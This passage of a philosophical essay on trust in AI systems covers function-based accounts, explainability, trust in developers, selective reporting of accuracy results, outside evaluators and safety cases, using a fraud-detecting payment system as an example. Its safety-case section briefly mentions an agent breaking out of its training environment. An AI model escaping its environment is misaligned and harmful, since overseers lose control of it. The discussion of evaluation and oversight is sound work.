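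J. Adam Carter raised a problem for this account in 2023. YouTube designed its recommendation system to keep people watching. If the system does this perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories, the account still seems to make it perfectly trustworthy. One solution is to count only functions that involve representing the world accurately, such as recognising tumours. But then AlphaCode, which writes programs, could never be trustworthy, however well it wrote them.

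Kelp and Simion accept that the recommender could be entirely trustworthy in keeping people watching, but deny that this makes it trustworthy in other ways. Similarly, a man can be a trustworthy gang member because he promptly carries out the killings his boss orders. They think the harm the recommender does is a reason for people to use it cautiously, change it or stop using it, but doesn't affect how trustworthy it is.

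This reply is consistent, but it means a user learns little from hearing that a system is trustworthy unless she also knows the system's purpose. Suppose the vendor earns a fee on every payment and has tuned the system to approve as many as it can without losing customers. The system could fulfil that function perfectly and still pay more scammers than the manager would like. She would need to find out its real purpose, which Lee and See listed as a separate kind of evidence.

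Another critic, Fei Song, objected that the account implies that machines can betray people. Kelp and Simion doubt that this implication is absurd. They draw on Hawley's point that people can predict something without being entitled to it, like the husband who expects dinner every night. An AI system's function, by contrast, creates a norm that users are entitled to expect the system to follow.

That doesn't seem to be enough for betrayal. If the man's wife had promised to cook, she would owe him dinner and would wrong him by not making it. A heart that stops beating also fails to do what it should, but it doesn't wrong the patient. The function account explains why the manager can say the system should have stopped a payment, but it gives her no reason to feel betrayed when it didn't.

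### A separate kind of trust for machines

Zanotti and colleagues think the phrase "trustworthy AI" is useful because people need a term for systems that are reliable and also acceptable in other respects. The European guidelines list seven requirements for trustworthy AI. Accuracy and resistance to attack fall under just one of them, technical robustness and safety, while others include privacy, fairness and human oversight. For example, a program that detects skin cancer may do very well in tests but much worse on dark skin if the test pictures included few dark-skinned patients.

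Zanotti and colleagues therefore propose two notions of trust, one for people and one for AI systems, with a shared core. In both, the trusted party has to be reliable, but that isn't enough, because the truster is vulnerable and wants further assurance. In their example, someone climbs a rickety ladder while a colleague, Jessie, holds it. The climber can't be certain that Jessie won't let go, but Jessie's moral obligation to hold on offers some assurance. With an AI system, the assurance comes from things like fairness, transparency and human oversight.

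The two assurances work differently. Jessie's obligation gives Jessie a reason to hold on when the ladder starts to slip, whereas fairness is another property of the system that somebody has to check. Shen would add it to the contract and test for it. The proposal captures what users want from both people and machines, but doesn't show that the machine has anything like Jessie's reason. Zanotti and colleagues themselves mention the more modest option of treating talk of trusting AI as a metaphor. Donati also looks for a middle position, rejecting both the view that trust in autonomous agents is simply misplaced and the view that "genuine" trust applies to them. She argues that dealing with them is morally more complex than relying on objects.

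The kind of trust at issue also affects whether a system has to be explainable. Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, argues as follows:

1. Some kinds of trust plausibly require explainability, but those kinds aren't appropriate for AI.
2. The kinds that are appropriate for AI don't require it.
3. So explainability isn't necessary for the trust in AI that matters.

In the radio interview *AI, reliability and trust* (ABC's Philosopher's Zone, 2025), he explains why one kind of trust in AI systems is inappropriate. Someone who trusts a friend to feed her cat may expect him to feel obliged to do it. She can expect the same of an AI system, but that would probably be a mistake, because it isn't clear that the system can respond to her morally. A more suitable kind of trust involves giving the system authority to make certain decisions, as a client does with a lawyer, and expecting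 it to work as its makers have said.

He also imagines a woman who finds an alien device in a field. It recommends recipes, and over time she discovers that it is extremely good at predicting what she will like. Nobody can explain how it works, even in principle, but it seems perfectly reasonable for her to rely on it. He accepts that it would be easier to rely on a system if we could explain it.

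Ning Fan has objected that such systems are too opaque to be proper objects of trust, while Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, thinks Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows. The example is convincing for recipes, because tomorrow's dinner is much like the dinners the device has already got right, and a mistake would at worst spoil an evening. If the device started recommending medicines, its record with recipes would give its owner little reason to take them. The manager wanted to see inside the payment system because the Friday email might be unlike anything in its record. So she may need an explanation to be justified in relying on the system for that email, even if trust in general doesn't require one.

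### A model shown to serve its user

Interpretability might reveal what a system's choices aim at, as well as the mechanism that produces them. Imagine that researchers with far better tools than today's examine a later version of the payment system and find that it represents how each possible action would affect the manager's firm, then chooses the one it predicts will leave the firm best off. When they suppress these representations, the system only follows its instructions literally. The pattern holds in hundreds of new situations, including some where the vendor would profit from a different choice, and it still holds after several updates.

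This would help her predict what the system will do. When she knew only that it compares bank details, she could tell little about how it would handle a scam in which a criminal poses as a new supplier. If she also knows that it acts for the firm's benefit, she has reason to expect it to look for signs of that scam too, much as she would with a colleague whose motives she knew.

The detective can also predict Victor from his motives, and she doesn't trust him. But Victor has the wrong motives, while this system apparently aims at what is good for the person relying on it. It is harder to say whether that aim is a real motive or only looks like one. Dennett would credit the system with a goal if doing so predicted its behaviour well. Currie would say it has no values, since she thinks such systems don't even have beliefs. The two could agree on all the researchers' measurements and still disagree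 about whether the system has a real motive.

The main accounts of trust don't all need that question settled, because they look for different things.

| Account | What the account requires | What the imagined finding adds |
|---|---|---|
| Gambetta | A high enough chance of helpful behaviour | Better grounds for the estimate |
| Hardin | An interest in keeping the relationship going | Nothing, unless the system serves the firm in order to keep it as a customer |
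| Baier | Good will | An aim that works like good will, though perhaps without any feeling |
| Jones | Treating the fact that someone is counting on it as a reason | Nothing yet, but researchers could test for it |
| Hawley | A commitment | Nothing, since a commitment depends on what somebody has undertaken to do |
| Holton | Readiness to hold the other responsible | Little, since the system may still not be responsible for anything |

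Researchers could test for what Jones has in mind by telling the system in some trials that a clerk will check each payment, and in others that the firm is depending on it alone. If the system took more care when told that nobody else would check, but no longer did so when researchers suppressed its representation of being relied on, it would be responding to the manager's dependence in roughly the way Jones describes.

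So such evidence could seriously weaken Ryan's argument on the affective account but barely affect it on the normative one. The case of guide dogs suggests that the affective part may sometimes be enough for trust. A guide dog learns to refuse a command that would take its owner into traffic, and seems to care about her, but nobody thinks it is morally responsible. Many owners would say they trust their dogs, and it isn't obvious that they are misusing the word. If they are right, a system with the aims in this example might deserve something closer to trust than a lock does. Someone who thinks trust requires moral responsibility will say that the owner only relies on her dog.

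The system still differs from both the dog and the colleague because the vendor gave it its aims and could train them away next week, perhaps without telling anyone. The colleague's good will might fade, but his employer can't replace it overnight. If the manager counts on the system to keep serving her firm, she is also counting on the vendor not to change the system's aims.

### Trust in the people behind the system

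Some philosophers conclude that people who talk about trusting AI really mean trusting the people responsible for it. Durán and Pozzi attribute this view to Margit Sutrop, who wrote in 2019 that people place such trust in the individuals and institutions that develop, deploy and use a system. On Philip Nickel's related view, a doctor who lets a program make some of her decisions trusts its designers through the program. She expects it to work as it should, and they are obliged to make sure it does.

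Joanna Bryson gives a moral reason for talking this way. If people come to regard AI systems as the sort of thing that deserves trust, companies can blame the system when something goes wrong. The vendor might refuse to refund the manager on the grounds that the system "decided" to pay the scammer.

Her likely reactions to such a loss also support the view. If the vendor knew that its system missed scams like the Friday email and left this out of its sales material, she could rightly feel betrayed by the vendor. If the vendor had tested the system thoroughly and honestly, and nobody could have foreseen the scam, she would be disappointed but might have no complaint against anyone.

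Durán and Pozzi object that developers can't always foresee what a system that learns will do, so trust in the system can't easily amount to trust in them. This counts against trusting developers to have anticipated every failure, but not against trusting them to look for failures, report the ones they find and fix them. Patients trust drug companies in that limited way, knowing that some side effects appear only after thousands of people have taken a drug.

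The owner of the alien device has no developer to trust, but she can still be right to rely on the device. Sutrop could agree, since she denies only that people can *trust* a system. But the owner built up the device's record herself, over many dinners. The manager had no part in testing the payment system, so even the manager's reliance on it depends on what other people have told her.

Other proposals extend trust beyond the AI system itself. Von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, suggests asking whether the whole social and technical setting around a system deserves trust, rather than just the system. Song thinks people should trust a network of people and machines if the people in it are trustworthy and the machines reliable. Kelp and Simion reply that a network can treat some groups unjustly even if every part of it works well. For example, an honest vendor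 could sell a reliable fraud detector to a conscientious manager, and small foreign suppliers might still wait weeks longer to be paid because their invoices look unusual. Somebody therefore has to examine how the parts work together.

### What users have to take on trust

Zholia Alemi practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without medical qualifications before a court found her guilty of fraud. Durán and Pozzi use her case to show that people who lack information can trust someone who doesn't deserve it. Her patients could reasonably assume that somebody had checked her degree. The manager similarly assumes that the payment system's vendor kept the test invoices out of the training data, marked the answers correctly, and sold her the version it tested.

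She also has to assume that the vendor isn't choosing which results to show her. Suppose the system's true accuracy is 95 per cent, and the vendor tries it on ten different sets of 100 invoices. It has about a 12 per cent chance of scoring 98 or more on any one set, so the chance that it does so at least once is

1 − 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 0.72.

The vendor could then advertise 98 per cent without lying. When a wrong payment costs $190, a system that is right 95 per cent of the time gains the manager nothing on average. She couldn't discover the problem by studying the published test, because nothing is wrong with that test, so she would have to know about the other nine tests.

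Selection can distort evidence from inside the system just as easily. If the vendor shows her five traced decisions in which the system compared the bank details, she needs to know how many decisions the vendor traced in total and what it found in the rest.

An outside evaluator can help if he chooses the cases himself, keeps them from the vendor until the test, and publishes the result whatever it is. The 98 per cent would then be one fair result rather than the best of ten. But an evaluator who depends on a developer for access may not have that freedom. METR, for example, needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

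A developer could go further and let evaluators from another organisation work inside the company. They could see tests that the company ran but never published, early versions that misbehaved, and changes made shortly before release. This addresses selection much better than a single outside test. But evaluators who share an office with the developers may come to see things their way, and confidentiality agreements may stop them from telling users what they found. The arrangement protects the manager only if the evaluators can publish a bad result or stop a release.

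Outsiders can judge a developer's reasoning as well as its results. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In its safety case, the vendor might claim that the system will never send money to unconfirmed bank details, because it always compares them with the firm's records and a separate program blocks any payment that doesn't match. A reviewer could ask what happens when a supplier has no record, and whether anyone has tested the two safeguards together.

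A developer could also write a safety case before training a model. Tests of the finished model come too late to prevent harm it causes during training, such as an agent breaking out of its training environment. But nobody can test a model before it is trained, so the case has to rest on evidence from earlier models and on the safeguards around the training run. The reviewer should therefore ask what would make the developer stop. Since the developer writes the argument and usually wants to go ahead, it matters a great deal whether the reviewer can refuse.

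All this moves some of the manager's trust from the vendor to the evaluator, whom she will probably never meet. But she doesn't need to know either of them well. She can ask who pays the evaluator, whether he has ever published a result that a client disliked, and whether a second evaluator found the same thing. If he signs off on tests he never read, she can hold him responsible, which she can't do with the payment system.
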